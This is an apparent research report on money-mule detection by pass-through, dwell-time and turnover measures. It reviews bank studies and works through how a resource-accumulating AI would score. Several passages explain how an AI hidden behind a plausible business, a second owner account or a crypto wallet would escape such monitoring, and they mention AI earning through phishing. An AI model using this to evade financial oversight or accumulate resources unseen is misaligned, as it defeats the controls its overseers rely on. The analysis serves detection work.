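At least in principle, the bank can still compare a new student account with other new student accounts and with what it learned about the customer when she applied. The student who forwarded the teacher's money would stand out in both comparisons. But Zhang and colleagues warn that mules often behave like legitimate customers when they join and for some time afterwards. A recruiter who can wait a few months can give an account an ordinary history before using it.

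Buying an old account is quicker, and the second mule in the teacher's example had sold his login details. In such cases the bank's best evidence is the account's own history, because the buyer's first large transfer looks nothing like the years of grocery and rent payments before it.

### A payment processor

A payment processor collects money from shops' customers and passes it on to the shops. Suppose one collects $1 million a day for 500 shops and pays them $975,000 the next day, keeping a 2.5 percent fee. Its pass-through ratio is 0.975 and money stays in its account for about a day, much as the owner would have told the bank to expect when opening the account. The processor is normal by all three comparisons, so the bank can leave it alone without deciding whether a one-day stay is suspicious in general.

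Suppose some of the shops are fake, and criminals use them to put an extra $30,000 a day through the processor. The daily total rises by 3 percent, which no bank would treat as unusual for the account, yet over 250 working days the extra money comes to $7.5 million. The processor could find the fake shops in its own records, but its bank sees mostly totals. All three comparisons measure speed or volume relative to what is normal for the account, so the amount a criminal can hide grows with the size of the business.

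Refusing to serve processors would be a crude solution. In the FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, regulators encourage banks to manage individual relationships instead of turning away whole categories of customers. According to the FDIC (2024), which insures American bank deposits, no rule requires extra checks for any particular type of customer. The checks should match the risk of the relationship. A bank could reasonably ask a processor for a list of its shops and test a few of them. The bank would learn more from this than from another measure of how fast the total moves.

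### An account opened as a trading firm

A trading firm is harder to judge because almost any speed fits its stated purpose. It may send money to a broker within minutes of receiving it, or hold it for weeks until prices change. Someone who wanted to move criminal money quickly could therefore claim to run a trading firm to explain the speed.

The bank can still check where the money goes:

explained share = payments to the kinds of payee the business would have ÷ all payments out

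Suppose a firm pays out $400,000 in a month, $380,000 to a broker and $20,000 to staff and a landlord. Its explained share is 100 percent. A second firm also pays out $400,000, but $60,000 goes to a broker and $340,000 to 45 people with no apparent connection to the firm, so its explained share is 15 percent. The two firms may have the same turnover, pass-through ratio and dwell time, and differ only in whom they pay.

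A launderer posing as a trading firm could pass a check of speed against expected business by sending the money to a real broker, making a few trades and withdrawing it. The check makes his work slower and more expensive, and he would also have to satisfy the broker. But speed does almost nothing to distinguish him from a real trading firm, so the bank catches him by looking at the payees, the source of the money or the broker's records.

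### An AI behind a plausible business

Suppose an accumulating AI runs a company that sells translations online. Its human owner opened the account and truthfully described the business. Customers pay by card, and the AI spends the revenue on computing power and advertising, as a bank would expect of an online translation company. The bank might not expect hourly payments to suppliers, but its file on the customer probably has nothing about how often the company pays its bills.

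The bank also has little reason to ask who decides on the payments. The FFIEC suggests collecting details such as who owns or controls the account, the type of business and where it operates, but not whether a person or a program directs the spending. If an analyst did ask, the owner could answer that software runs the company, which is not in itself a reason to suspect a crime.

The company's growth is the feature most likely to attract attention. If the company told the bank to expect sales of $20,000 a month, and reinvestment made them grow by 15 percent a month, sales would reach about $107,000 a month after a year. The FFIEC lists significant and unexplained changes in activity among the reasons to review a customer, but the owner could explain this change and produce invoices to support the explanation. The bank would then update the file and use the higher sales as the new baseline.

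An owner who wanted to hide the AI could choose a business description that fits its payments, much as a launderer might register a trading firm. Comparing payments with the expected business would be more likely to catch an owner who had not thought to do this. If the same AI ran the same business through a student's personal account, hundreds of card payments from strangers and hourly bills for computing power would look out of place within days.

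## How well the measures find known mules

The three views lead to different predictions about mules investigators have already identified. If moving money quickly is a sign of a mule account, a detector that measures how long money stays should find many more of these mules than one that does not. If honest customers also move money quickly, or if speed means little without knowledge of the customer's business, measuring this should help less.

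Researchers use an ablation to test how much a measure helps a detector find mules. They train the detector on accounts that investigators have sorted into mules and others, then retrain it without that measure and compare the results. If, for example, a detector finds 300 of 373 mules with dwell time and 290 without it, for the same number of false alarms, dwell time has helped find ten more. The result also depends on which other measures the detector uses, because a seven-day ratio of credits to debits can partly substitute for dwell time.

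Three studies published between July and October 2026 included some measure of speed or flow in their detectors. They cover a bank in Singapore, retail accounts in India, and simulated payments standing in for Rwandan mobile money. All three detectors did far better than chance, but it is harder to tell how much speed contributed.

### OCBC's model against its old rules

The best evidence from daily use comes from OCBC, because its analysts checked the customers the model flagged. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 1,680 known mules, identified by police seizure orders or confirmed by the bank's analysts, and 496 customers whom investigators had cleared. They also added unlabeled customers, whom they counted as innocent, until the data held five non-mules for every mule, because a real bank has far more honest customers than mules.

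The model uses LightGBM, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its 280 inputs include the credit-to-debit and velocity ratios, how often money passes through an account, and how much.

In live use, analysts confirmed 89 percent of the model's alerts as mules, compared with 61 percent under the bank's previous rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Multiplying these figures gives a rough idea of what the analysts gained:

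| | Old rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Share confirmed as mules | 61 percent | 89 percent |
| Confirmed mules per month | About 129 | About 269 |
| Innocent customers reviewed per month | About 82 | About 33 |

On these figures, the model doubled the number of mules found and more than halved the time spent on innocent customers. But the figures cover one month at one bank, and they are not quite consistent. Zhang and colleagues also report that analysts reviewed 100 cases a week for four weeks, which would be 400 cases, not 302.

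The explanations that came with the alerts may also have improved the model's results. For each alert, a language model wrote an explanation of why the customer looked suspicious. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may influence analysts' judgment. An analyst who has just read a persuasive case against a customer may be quicker to confirm the alert, and alerts from the old rules presumably came without explanations.

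The comparison shows little about speed, because the old rules already used transaction velocity and the ratio of money in to money out. The rules applied each threshold separately, while the model weighs hundreds of features together. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the improvement, since a mule may look only slightly unusual on each feature but very unusual on all combined. That is plausible, but a model without speed features might also have beaten the rules.

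### What the OCBC model relies on

Zhang and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each customer's score among the features. A feature's value is positive if it raised the customer's estimated risk and negative if it lowered it. They ranked the features by influence by averaging the size of these values, ignoring their signs, over 400 customers.

The customer's age had the most influence, followed by the number of accounts opened and the time since the latest one was opened. These three features made up 19.5 percent of the total influence. The next twelve, all describing transactions, made up 26.5 percent. Credit-to-debit ratios over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and the size of the smallest payments received were prominent among them. The other 265 features made up the remaining 54 percent.

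Each of the top three therefore had about three times the influence of a typical flow feature, although the flow features had more influence in total. This partly supports judging speed against the customer, since the model makes heavy use of facts about the customer. However, age and the number of accounts describe a type of customer, not the business a bank expects from a particular one.

An influence ranking also can't replace an ablation. Four ratios calculated over overlapping windows carry much of the same information, so retraining without one of them might barely reduce performance, while removing all four might reduce it a lot. None of the ratios measures dwell time.

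Zhang and colleagues write that low activity and small credits pushed SHAP values down, and conclude that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule than busy ones. But according to their chart's caption, a negative value means lower risk, so low activity would make a customer look less like a mule. Because the conclusion and the caption conflict, neither is a safe basis for judging quiet accounts.

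The labels may also make speed look more useful than it is. Analysts could confirm a mule only after something drew their attention to the customer, and at OCBC that was often a rule about velocity or flow ratios. Mules who moved money slowly would then be less likely to enter the training data, and a model trained on the fast ones would learn to associate mules with speed. The seizure orders are less prone to this problem because police inquiries often start with a victim, but Zhang and colleagues do not break down the 1,680 mules by source.

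A bank may need to know little about how fast money moves through an account to identify a mule. The written explanations for two confirmed mules don't include how long the money stayed. One lists a jump in activity over seven days, five open accounts, and the recent opening of one of them. The other lists payments from 97 different people and payments to nine countries within 180 days, with a fairly low total value.

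Some alerts came before any suspicious money had moved, so a measure of speed could not have raised them. Analysts reported that customers with low transaction values but other warning signs often showed harmful activity within a few weeks, so the bank could watch them in the meantime.

### Totals and connections in the Indian data

The Indian study has many more labeled accounts and a fairer comparison between methods. Ahmad and Deodhar used 94,063 accounts, 2.6 percent of which belonged to confirmed mules, and payments from July 2020 to July 2025. They trained five models on 70 percent of the accounts, tuned them on another 15 percent and tested them on the rest.

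Their own model treats the bank's database as a graph, in which every account, payment, customer and address is a point and a line joins any two points that the database links. To score an account, the model collects information in three steps outward. The first covers the account's own payments and its owner's address, the second covers the people and businesses paid and other accounts at the same address, and the third covers the activity around those. Two mules who send money to the same person are therefore near each other in the graph, even if neither looks odd alone. RelGNN, a more elaborate graph model, received the same data.

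The three tree models, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, received 58 features for each account. Of these, 28 summarize the account's payments, including counts, amounts, the split between debits and credits, and the number of different counterparties. They don't cover who those counterparties dealt with.

Each model flags accounts that score above its own cut-off, which Ahmad and Deodhar chose using the tuning accounts to balance precision and recall. The last two columns show the number of mules among each model's highest-scoring accounts, regardless of the cut-off.

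| Model | Mules found, of 373 | False alarms | Mules in first 100 alerts | Mules in first 500 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and Deodhar's graph model | 337 | 68 | 92 | 340 |
| RelGNN | 295 | 76 | 96 | 338 |
| XGBoost | 236 | 88 | 99 | 281 |
| LightGBM | 222 | 58 | 98 | 282 |
| CatBoost | 229 | 98 | 96 | 281 |

Ahmad and Deodhar report that their graph model found 115 more mules than LightGBM, the tree model with the best balance of precision and recall. It found 101 more than XGBoost, which found the most mules of the three tree models. Part of each gap comes from the cut-offs, since the graph model raised 405 alerts and XGBoost only 324. With 500 alerts each, the gap shrinks to about 60 mules.

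The trees did as well as the graph models in the first hundred alerts, and slightly better than Ahmad and Deodhar's own, probably because those alerts cover the mules that are easiest to find. The test had 373 mules, so a detector can fill a hundred alerts by finding only the most obvious quarter. An account that receives money from many unfamiliar senders and sends large sums out again stands out from its own totals, so information about its neighbors adds little.

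The less obvious mules appear after the first 100 alerts, and their totals look much like other customers'. From the 101st to the 500th alert, XGBoost was correct on 182 of 400 and the graph model on 248. Ahmad and Deodhar attribute the difference mainly to information that XGBoost lacks, including shared counterparties and addresses, the activity connected through them, and the order of events.

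One of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained two versions of the graph model. Both could collect up to 4,096 links from the account itself, but one could collect many more at the second and third steps outward. That version raised the average precision across all cut-offs from 0.746 to 0.815, while the trees scored between 0.72 and 0.73. Most of the graph model's advantage over the trees therefore came from looking further beyond the account. They trained each version only once, so some of the gain may be luck.

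None of this tests dwell time. Ahmad and Deodhar could not calculate turnover because they had removed the account balances, which the bank recorded when it reported the data and which could have revealed what happened after an investigation. A researcher could still estimate dwell time from the dates and amounts with a matching rule, but the tree features did not include such an estimate. The nearest feature was the split between debits and credits over the account's whole visible history, which has the same weakness as a pass-through ratio without a time limit.

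XGBoost therefore had no direct measure of how long money stayed, yet 99 of the top 100 in its ranking were mules. This counts somewhat against the view that speed is what exposes a mule, but the totals may reflect the same behavior indirectly. The graph model received the date of each payment, but its data did not pair each deposit with the withdrawal that followed. It also measured the age of payments in days, so it could not easily detect that money had left within forty minutes.

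The study's cutoff dates may make every model look better than it is. Ahmad and Deodhar ended each mule's history one day before the investigation ended, and every other account's history one day before its last payment. Many honest accounts were presumably still in use when the records stopped in July 2025, so their histories would end around then, while the mules' histories could end in any year. A model might learn to recognize honest accounts partly by the date their histories end. Ahmad and Deodhar recognize this kind of risk and recommend tying the cutoff date to something other than the account's own activity.

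### An ablation on simulated payments

The Rwandan study includes an ablation, although its data come from a simulator. Nahimana and Gaba used 9.5 million payments, about one in a thousand of which the simulator had labeled as laundering. They trained their models on the earlier payments and tested them on the last 1.43 million, which included about 1,697 laundering payments. The models score each payment separately, so the results don't show how many mule accounts a bank would find.

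LightGBM raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. It missed the other 1,633 laundering payments, so its recall was under 4 percent. Its average precision across all cut-offs was 0.047, about forty times what random guessing would achieve but still very low. Simple rules about large amounts and cross-border payments found 525 laundering payments but also raised almost 152,000 false alarms.

Nahimana and Gaba then retrained LightGBM without its behavioral features, which are totals over recent hours and days, velocity, net flows and the number of different counterparties.

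| Version of the model | Average precision | Laundering payments found, of 1,697 |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.047 | 64 |
| Without behavioral features | 0.032 | About 40 |
| Without time of day and day of week | 0.039 | About 49 |

The model found 40 payments without the behavioral features and about 24 more with all of them included. That is a substantial proportional gain, but velocity and net flows may have contributed most of it or none, because Nahimana and Gaba never removed either of them alone.

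Velocity probably added nothing in this study, because it is an amount per hour and Nahimana and Gaba also gave the model the total amount for the same period. For a one-hour window the two numbers are identical, and for a one-day window one is the other divided by 24. A decision tree only tests whether a number is above some value, so it can make the same splits with either. The ratio of inflows to outflows and the net flow contain information that the totals lack, but they don't record how long a particular payment stayed in the account.

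The model's ranking of its features put the amount first, followed by the hour and the day of the week. This seems to conflict with Nahimana and Gaba's remark that measures of recent activity matter more than amounts. Most of the laundering payments that LightGBM missed were between 1,000 and 10,000 in the simulator's currency. Nahimana and Gaba explain that such payments are not unusual in size or tempo.

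A simulator's designers decide how its launderers behave, so an ablation on simulated data partly measures how well the features match the designers' assumptions. In *TRACK*, Lim, Tae and colleagues (2026) ran the same detector on three simulated banking datasets and got average precision of 0.467, 0.929 and 0.998. Nahimana and Gaba also trained each version of their model only once and give no margin of error. They describe their results as evidence about a method, not a forecast of how it would perform in Rwanda.

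### Detectors that use dwell time directly

Lim and colleagues come closer to testing dwell time on real bank accounts. For each payment, their detector takes as inputs the time since the account last received money and the ratio of the payment to that deposit. For the student in the earlier example, who forwarded $8,550 of the teacher's $9,000, these would have been 40 minutes and 0.95.

This is a simplified form of last-in-first-out, and a small deposit can distort it. If a friend had sent the student $5 one minute before she forwarded the money, the time would have been one minute and the ratio 1,710. A model might still flag that as unusual, but the measures would no longer show a payment passing straight through.

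Lim and colleagues tested the detector on a private interbank network of 452,816 accounts, about 2 percent of which had taken part in a flagged payment. The network is presumably Korean, since two of the researchers work at the payments institute KFTC in Seoul. The detector's average precision was 0.672, compared with 0.648 for XGBoost, which used summaries of each account. The detector and the best rival account-level model each found about 95 flagged accounts in their first hundred alerts. In the first thousand, the best rival found slightly more, about 752 compared with the detector's 738. As in India, models that relied on summaries did very well among the highest-ranked accounts.

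These accounts aren't all mules, because Lim and colleagues flagged both the sender's and the recipient's account for every flagged payment. The teacher's account would be flagged along with the account of the student who received his money. Lim and colleagues chose this label to test how well a detector can learn from account information alone, and they warn that it doesn't establish who was guilty.

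The ablations kept all the features and changed how the detector combined an account's payments. When it averaged them, average precision on the interbank network fell to 0.443. When it kept the strongest signals from individual payments, average precision was between 0.66 and 0.69. If a busy customer forwards one stolen payment among fifty ordinary ones, an average may hide it. This suggests that a bank should look at an account's most suspicious payments as well as its typical ones. It doesn't suggest that dwell time is what makes those payments suspicious.

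Speed stands almost alone in Climaco (2026), in *An Interpretable Approach to Money Laundering Detection in Transaction Graphs*, which searches Ethereum for quick pass-through without any training on known cases. The program pairs a transfer into an address with a transfer out if both satisfy these conditions:

- They are in the same currency.
- Each is worth at least 5,000 units of it.
- The outgoing transfer follows within about three and a half hours.
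- The two amounts differ by no more than 1 percent.

Each transfer can belong to at most one pair, and the program picks the arrangement that gives the most pairs. It flags an address with at least three pairs. It would miss the student because her commission makes the amounts differ by 5 percent. It would also miss the second mule because he forwarded everything only once.

Climaco started from an address under US sanctions, followed transfers four steps outward, and collected 11,978 addresses active between August 2022 and April 2023. The program flagged 283 of them, or 2.4 percent. The flagged addresses and those on the other side of the paired transfers form a network of 1,690 addresses, including the starting address and five other sanctioned addresses.

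That is suggestive, but it doesn't establish how reliable the rule is, because Climaco had no list of which other addresses were criminal and so couldn't calculate precision, recall or a false-alarm rate. The search also began next to a sanctioned address, so other sanctioned addresses were likely to be nearby whatever the rule flagged. The paper doesn't specify whether the five were among the 283 that passed money on or had only dealt with them. Running the same rule around an ordinary address with similar activity would have helped to test its reliability.

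*Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* does have such a comparison group. Its short-lived laundering accounts tended to have shorter lives than an equal number of randomly chosen normal accounts. An account's lifespan limits how long money can stay in it while the account is active, so this is indirect evidence of short stays. The laundering accounts also included an unusually high share of long-lived ones, because of the thieves who waited.

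No published study seems to have trained a detector on labeled bank accounts both with and without dwell time as a feature and compared the results. The MonLAD test doesn't provide this comparison, and its mules were artificial. OCBC could run the comparison fairly easily because it already has the labels and payment dates. Zhang and colleagues could add dwell time to their 280 features, retrain the model and count how many more mules it finds. They would also have to test it without the credit-to-debit ratios to see whether dwell time adds new information or only repeats what is in the ratios.

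### Why the results don't carry over to other automated accounts

The evidence supports using flow ratios alongside other signs to find mules. It is more consistent with speed needing context than with speed being enough on its own, but the missing ablation could still show that precise timing helps find many more mules.

Even a strong result for mules would not show how well speed identifies other automated accounts, because a detector is trained to separate the groups in its training data. OCBC's model was trained to distinguish mules from the bank's other customers, and the Indian models were trained to distinguish them from retail account holders. Neither study includes separate results for treasury sweeps, trading bots or robo-advisers.

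A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a very high one in a small group. Ahmad and Deodhar's graph model wrongly flagged 68 of 13,737 accounts, or 0.5 percent. If 60 of the 13,737 were business accounts that software emptied every evening, and the model flagged all of them, the overall rate would still be 0.5 percent, but the rate for those 60 would be 100 percent. The published figures don't rule this out.

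The features may also mean something different for a company. Age has the most influence on OCBC's scores, and a company has no date of birth. Zhang and colleagues fill in missing numbers with zero, which makes sense for a count of payments. If the bank ran a company's account through the same model, the missing age could be set to zero.

Climaco's rule doesn't depend on age, but it has trouble distinguishing criminals from traders. The bot that swaps $10,000 between two dollar tokens every 7.2 minutes would meet all the rule's conditions, since it receives each token and pays out nearly the same amount of it minutes later. Climaco found that only three of the 283 flagged addresses were programs stored on the blockchain, and concluded that automated contracts were not causing the pattern. But software running on an ordinary computer can also control an address, so the other 280 could belong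 to people, bots or both.

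## How an AI that accumulates money would score

Nobody seems to have run a money-mule detector on an AI that earns money and reinvests it. But turnover, pass-through and dwell time depend only on the times and amounts of payments, so anyone can calculate how such an AI would score. The result depends mostly on whether the bank looks at one of the owner's accounts or all of them.

### Thirty days of income

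Suppose an AI sells a service online, and every morning a card company sends the revenue to the AI owner's bank account in a single $200 transfer. Ten minutes later, the AI sends $140 to a brokerage account in the owner's name, where it buys shares, and pays $60 for computing power. It does this for 30 days, and the bank account starts and ends empty.

The bank account receives $6,000 and pays out $6,000, so its pass-through ratio is 1.0. Every dollar stays for ten minutes, a quarter of the time the student took to forward the teacher's money. The account holds $200 for ten minutes a day and nothing the rest of the time, so its average balance is about $1.39 and its turnover for the month is 4,320. Little's law gives the same figure, since 30 days contain 4,320 periods of ten minutes.

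The consolidated view adds the brokerage account and removes the 30 transfers of $140. Here, shares count at cost as money the owner still has, because the owner can sell them, and computing power counts as spent. The owner paid others $1,800 of the $6,000 received, a pass-through ratio of 0.30, and kept $4,200. Holdings averaged about $2,170, so turnover was 0.83.

Dwell time in the consolidated view depends on the matching rule. Under last-in-first-out, the $1,800 that left had stayed for ten minutes. Under first-in-first-out, it was the first $1,800 to arrive, which came in over the first nine days and stayed for ten and a half days on average. Both figures exclude the $4,200 that had not left.

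None of these measures depends on the size of the sums. If the AI earned $20,000 a day and divided it the same way, pass-through, dwell time and turnover would be identical, even though the owner would have kept $420,000 after a month. Someone worried about how much an AI is accumulating would have to look at the amounts.

### Four other customers

The same calculations for four other customers give the AI something to stand beside:

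- A mule receives $200 a day, sends $190 to a stranger ten minutes later and leaves the $10 commission in the account. The mule has no other accounts.
- A company collects $200 a day at an even rate over eight hours, and its bank then sweeps the money into a main account. The main account already holds several weeks' money and pays suppliers and staff $170 every morning.
- A trading bot swaps its whole $10,000 from one dollar token to another 200 times a day, as in the earlier example. Its owner adds nothing and withdraws nothing.
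- A robo-adviser's customer receives $6,000 in pay on the first of the month and sends $500 to the adviser, which invests it a day later. She spends the other $5,500 evenly over the month.

The "one account" columns cover the AI's bank account, the mule's account, the company's collecting account, the bot's trading account and the customer's cash at the adviser. The other columns cover everything each owner has.

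| Customer | Ratio, one account | Stay, one account | Turnover, one account | Ratio, all accounts | Left the owner within an hour | Added to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.0 | 10 minutes | 4,320 | 0.30 | 30% | $4,200 |
| Mule | 0.95 | 10 minutes | 36 | 0.95 | 95% | $300 |
| Swept company | 1.0 | 4 hours | 180 | 0.85 | None | $900 |
| Trading bot | 1.0 | 7.2 minutes | 6,000 | Undefined | None | None |
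| Robo-adviser's customer | 1.0 | 1 day | 30 | 0.92 | Almost none | $500 |

Based on its bank account alone, the AI looks more like a money mule than the actual mule does. Both send money out after ten minutes, but the mule's commission builds up in its account, which raises the average balance and lowers turnover to 36.

The consolidated view clearly separates the AI from the mule. The AI's ratio falls to 0.30 because most of its money went to another account of the same owner, while the mule's stays at 0.95 because the money went to somebody else. But people who save or invest also keep money in their own name, so in this view the AI looks like an ordinary investor.

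The AI is still an unusual investor, because it keeps 70 percent of its income while the robo-adviser's customer keeps 8 percent. A bank that ranked households by the share of income they kept would probably find it near the top, along with people whose partners pay the bills, adults living with their parents and retirees who reinvest their dividends. None of them has done anything a bank would want to investigate. The AI's ratio is also just its running costs divided by its income. If it spent $170 of its $200 on computing, its ratio would be the same as the company's.

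A second possible difference is the share of money that leaves the owner within an hour, which is 30 percent for the AI, higher than for any of the others except the mule. But a person whose rent goes out on payday could easily reach 30 percent, and an AI that paid its computing bill at the end of the month would be close to zero. This column is more useful for identifying the mule than for identifying the AI, because the consolidated ratio barely separates the mule (0.95) from a customer who spends most of her pay (0.92).

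All of this requires the two accounts to be in the same name. If one belonged to a company and the other to its only shareholder, the ratio would return to 1.0 even though the AI had done the same thing. An analyst would probably clear that up quickly, since daily transfers to a well-known broker have an obvious explanation, but would still not know whether a person or a program had ordered them.

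### If the AI buys only computing power

An AI might find that more computing power earns it more than shares would, and spend the whole $200 on it each morning. The bank account still has a ratio of 1.0, a ten-minute stay and a turnover of 4,320. The consolidated figures are now the same, because the owner has no other account to add. All of the money leaves the owner within an hour, and none is saved. The money stays for ten minutes, as the mule's does, and the AI is more extreme than the mule on every other measure in the table.

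The consolidated view therefore separates the AI from a mule only if the AI saves money. An AI that reinvests everything in its business may still be accumulating customers, better software or equipment, but bank records don't show what these are worth. In those records, paying to rent a server looks the same as paying to buy one, although an accountant would list only the bought server as an asset.

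Growth would not change these measures either. If the extra computing raised the AI's income by 1 percent a day, it would be receiving about $270 a day after 30 days, with the same pass-through ratio, dwell time and turnover as on the first day.

As with the two trading firms earlier, the bank would have to check whom the AI paid, but a supplier of computing power is an ordinary payee for an online business. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems that could pay for their own operation and suggests, among other precautions, monitoring unusual patterns in how software obtains computing resources. Companies that rent out computers are better placed to do this than a bank, which sees only the payments.

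### If the AI holds only cryptocurrency

Suppose instead customers pay the AI $200 a day in stablecoins. It spends $60 on computing ten minutes later and leaves the other $140 in the same wallet, an address it controls with a digital key. The wallet's ratio is 0.30, its turnover is 0.83 and it holds $4,200 after 30 days. The AI with a bank account had these figures only in the consolidated view. Both AIs earn, spend and save the same amounts, but the account that receives the income has a turnover of 4,320 in the bank case and 0.83 in the wallet case, because the two AIs keep their savings in different places.

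If the AI swapped the $140 for ether each day, a record of its stablecoins alone would again show everything leaving after ten minutes, as with the trading bot. Counting every coin in the wallet at its purchase price would bring the figure back to 0.30.

Qu and colleagues expect AI systems that support themselves to rely on cryptocurrency, because software has no legal identity and could not easily open a bank account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* treats the wallet as a necessary part of such a system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, is more skeptical. It points out that AI programs can already use ordinary financial services, and that a wallet makes payments convenient to automate but does not make the software more intelligent or harder to shut down. An AI has no particular need for cryptocurrency if a person or company is willing to put its name on an account,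 but would need it much more without such a backer.

### What a week's delay would cost

The AI gains very little by moving the money within ten minutes. If $200 sits in the bank for a week instead of earning 5 percent a year, the lost return is 200 × 0.05 × 7 ÷ 365, or about 19 cents. At 1 percent a day, the loss is 200 × (1.01⁷ − 1), or about $14. Very few investments pay 1 percent a day for long, since that rate would turn $200 into more than $7,500 in a year.

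At the 1 percent hourly chance of a freeze used earlier, a launderer who waits a week has about an 82 percent chance of losing the whole $200, for an average loss of $163. That is more than eleven times what the AI would lose at 1 percent a day and about 850 times the 19 cents it would lose at 5 percent a year. The freeze rate is invented, but the launderer's average loss would still exceed 19 cents if the chance of a freeze during the week were only one in a thousand.

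The AI's $60 for computing may be more urgent than the $140 for shares. If the supplier wants payment in advance and the AI can't work without computing, a missed day costs the AI its $140 surplus. An AI that could still make a high return on more computing would have little reason to buy shares that return 5 percent, so buying them suggests that it has run out of better uses for the money. A fast-growing AI would therefore have a reason to hurry and nothing left over, while one with savings to invest could easily wait.

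Software may move money at once because nobody told it to wait. A person who invests once a month avoids the trouble of doing it every day, but a program that already runs every morning gains nothing by waiting if transfers are free. An openly run AI could therefore move money quickly because of how it was written, without the threat of a freeze that makes launderers hurry. This makes speed weaker evidence of laundering.

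The argument about delay applies best to AI systems that operate openly and earn their money lawfully. Qu and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for steady revenue may earn more from spam or phishing than from honest work. Money taken from victims carries the same risk of a freeze whether a person or a program took it. An AI running without its owner's permission could also lose its money as soon as the owner noticed.

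### AI systems that have run shops and made deals

Companies have published several accounts of AI systems handling money, though none of these systems both controlled its earnings and decided how to reinvest them. The best known is Project Vend, in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its partner Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison writes in *Project Vend*, a blog post on the first phase, that the instructions told Claude to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude lost money over time.

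Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weekly losses became rare in a second phase, which had newer models, more shops and better tools, including a browser and a record of what each item had cost. The AI could create links for customers to pay before it placed an order, but it could not pay for anything itself, so that it would always check with a person before buying. Dwell time would therefore have depended partly on how quickly someone answered.

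The report includes charts of sales and profit but no list of payments or balances, so nobody can calculate any of the three measures from it. In a message the report quotes, a second AI acting as the shop's chief executive put one day's revenue at $408.75, or 208 percent of target. The daily target was therefore about $197, almost the same as in the $200 example. The message is not a reliable set of accounts, because it gives the gap between the $15,000 quarterly target and the $2,649.20 of revenue so far as $12,287.25, when it should be $12,350.80.

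An AI that must not run out of money, as the bankruptcy rule requires, also has a reason to keep some back. If the AI with $200 a day kept a week's computing costs, $420, in its bank account, its turnover for the 30 days would be about 14 instead of 4,320. Emptying the account every morning, as in the example, is an extreme case, and a cautiously run business would probably have lower turnover.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold goods for the company's staff in an internal marketplace, bargaining and closing deals without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic ran four versions at once, and only one led to a real exchange of goods. The experiment documents AI systems deciding on trades but includes no figures for how long anyone held the money.

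### Live trading contests

Contests in which AI models trade real money provide more information about timing. In the first season of Alpha Arena, the firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures, contracts that pay out according to price changes. Traders can use leverage, taking positions larger than the money they put down. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received new market data every two or three minutes and chose whether to buy, sell, hold or close a position.

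In one trade that Nof1 follows in detail, Claude bet that bitcoin would rise, with a position of about $67,000 at 20 times leverage, which tied up about $3,350 of its own money. It held the position for 15 hours and 44 minutes and reviewed it 443 times, about once every two minutes, before the price reached its target. If it had traded that $3,350 at the same pace for 30 days, turnover would have been about 46, so the money would have moved less than twice a day despite the frequent reviews.

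One illustrative trade can't establish a typical pace, and Nof1 found large differences between models. In trial runs, Grok 4 held positions longest and Gemini 2.5 Pro traded most often. At first, the models traded so often, for such small gains, that fees dominated their results, so Nof1 changed the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades.

Most AI models in these trading contests did not accumulate money. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, the best model finished in November 2025 with $12,231 and the worst with $4,126. Together, the six turned $60,000 into about $42,300, a loss of 30 percent in just over two weeks. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, a version of Grok won the next contest with an average gain of 12 percent. ThinkAdvisor (2026) observed that models in such contests mostly lose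 money and that the contests tend to be short, perhaps for that reason.

The contests also show little about what an AI would do with a profit. Any gains stayed in the trading account, where the model could use them for its next trade. An outside bank, such as the bot owner's, would have seen none of the trades.

### Thousands of AI traders

The largest record covers 3,505 vaults, programs on a blockchain that each held one user's ether and let an AI trade it. DX Research Group, the company that built the system, ran it for 21 days in February and March 2026 and published two papers about it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 4,984 ether paid in and 4,589 paid out, a pass-through ratio of 0.92.

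This is close to the mule's 0.95, but the AI did not decide on any of those payments. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) explains that each AI could buy and sell 12 tokens, but only the owners could withdraw money. The payments were therefore transfers between an owner's own accounts, and the consolidated view would remove them. The ratio is also a poor guide to profits. The median vault returned about half of what its owner had put in, and only 16.2 percent of vaults made money. The total could still reach 92 percent if large vaults did better than small ones, or if owners withdrew ether that the AI had never traded.

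The system called on the AI traders in the vaults 7.5 million times and recorded about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, or one for every 25 calls. Users could set how actively their AI traded on a scale from 1 to 5. With a call about every five minutes, it traded on 2.8 percent of calls at the lowest setting, or roughly 8 times a day, and on 16.8 percent at the highest, or roughly 48 times a day. The same model moved money six times as often when the user chose the highest setting instead of the lowest, so a record of its speed would have reflected the user's choice as much as anything about AI.

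The company's later system comes closest to a direct comparison between AI and human holding times. Its users created AI traders for cryptocurrency futures between June and August 2026. Over four days in August, the AI traders held positions for a median of 2.05 hours, compared with 2.18 hours for a sample of small traders on the same exchange. This eight-minute difference is too small to tell the groups apart by median holding time alone.

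The comparison has several weaknesses. Most of the AI accounts traded pretend money at live prices. The AI figures come from 353 completed trades and the others from 16,009. Some of the supposedly human traders may have used bots. How long a trader holds a futures position also differs from how long money stays in an account, since the deposit behind the position can remain at the exchange for months.

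Quick trades did not make money here either. The median position held for more than a day gained 0.23 percent, while the median position closed within an hour lost 0.15 percent. Waiting may not have caused the gain, because traders may close losing positions sooner. As a group, the AI traders lost $217,000, most of it pretend money, in about seven weeks. Without fees, they would still have lost $148,000.

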